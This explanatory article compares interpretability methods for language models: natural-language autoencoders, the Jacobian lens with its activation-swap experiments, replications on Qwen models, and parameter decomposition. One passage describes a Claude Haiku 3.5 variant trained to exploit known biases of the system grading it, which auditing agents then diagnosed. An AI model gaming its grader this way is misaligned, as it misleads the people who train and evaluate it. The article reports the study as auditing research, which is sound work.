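The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. In another test, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and worked better than a random vector. This test is better evidence than the poem because the edit named neither the behaviour nor the answer.

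NLAs also beat SAEs in a test of discovery. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of the system that graded it, then had AI agents investigate why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the NLA started from copies of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the biases, whereas the SAE learned its directions from generic text that didn't mention them.

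### Directions defined by their effect on words

The Jacobian lens starts from the output. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in an earlier layer that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it from the average effect of a small change:

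J = average of ∂(final stream at this or a later token) / ∂(stream at this layer)

direction for a token = that token's row of (output weights × J)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it favours effects that hold across contexts. If J left its input unchanged, the method would be the same as the logit lens, which assumes that all layers use the same directions.

The lens's directions are chosen for their effect on words, so the more interesting experiments involve words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer 70%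 of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same information. For 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a part made from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Swapping these parts resembles an interchange intervention. The remainder is a more demanding control than a random direction because it carries information about the same concept.

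Each lens direction stands for a single token, which limits the concepts the method can identify. The directions also capture little of the model's activity, never explaining more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Some tasks didn't depend on them at all. When the team replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

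### Does the Jacobian lens work on open models?

All of those results come from Anthropic's models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, tried to reproduce them with two collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B. He described the outcome in a review for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A test on multilingual text and one on typos gave results similar to the original, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

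Swapping the intermediate step in two-step questions at first seemed to work. But swapping the final answer's direction was always more effective, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. If so, swapping France for China could work by partly swapping Paris for Beijing. Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, where intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network than answer swaps. The Qwen result doesn't rule the explanation out, so the best evidence that the lens finds steps in a model's reasoning has not yet been reproduced in an open model.

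Calculating the lens takes little data or compute. Ten short texts work almost as well as 1,000, and the team calculated a version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs. Nanda expects it to be about as useful as SAEs, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives.

*J-space, open models* describes further tests by Elie, who used an AI agent for most of the work and disclaims expertise in the field. Two sets of directions calculated separately for the same model had a similarity of about 0.997, where 1 means that the sets have the same pattern of angles and lengths. Sets from different models had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7.

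That is much better agreement than SAEs achieve, but it is a weaker test. The lens isn't trained, so it can't settle on a different solution, and two calculations differ only because they average over different text. The same average for a network with random weights would probably be stable too. Stability shows that researchers have measured the quantity accurately, but not that the model uses it as a unit.

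Elie also tested the idea that the middle layers keep information available for later use. In sequences of 128 tokens, the effect of a small change in a middle layer of a Qwen model seemed to level off with distance. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, the effect kept fading, and changes in early layers lasted longer than those in middle layers.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons, sentences and lens directions all describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original:

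W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

The pieces are trained so that, on any given text, most of them can be switched off with almost no change in the model's behavior. Each piece typically reads from one direction and writes to another, so it represents a small operation rather than a concept.

A layer that copies two numbers can be divided into two pieces in more than one way. One piece can copy the first number and the other the second, or one can copy their sum and the other their difference. In both cases, the pieces add up to the same weights. If most texts involve only one of the numbers, the first division needs one piece for each of those texts and the second needs two, so training favors the first.

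Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces and trains by running the model with different pieces switched off, so an ablation test is part of the method. Because the pieces have to add up to the real weights, there is less room for a hidden remainder like an SAE's reconstruction error. But like a dictionary, the decomposition still depends on the training text and on a preference for few pieces, so it needs the same controls. It is also harder to scale than an SAE, because training has to keep running the model, while an SAE can learn from stored activations of a single layer.

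### Putting them through one test

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in an appendix to the workspace paper, where an auditing agent tried to explain a Claude model's behaviour using different tools. In Nanda's summary, the Jacobian lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings, but not in others. Nanda isn't confident that the reference answers were correct.

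None of these studies compares all the alternatives by changing a single variable and checking that others stay the same, as RAVEL did for dictionaries. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for this because it already has Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and an NLA, the lens can be calculated from only a few short texts, and its neurons need no training. Using RAVEL's example, researchers could try to move Paris to Asia by replacing the values of selected neurons or latents with those from a text about Tokyo, swapping the lens directions for "Europe" and "Asia", or editing those words in the NLA's description. Each method would also have to leave other facts about Paris unchanged and outperform the same number of random directions of the same size.
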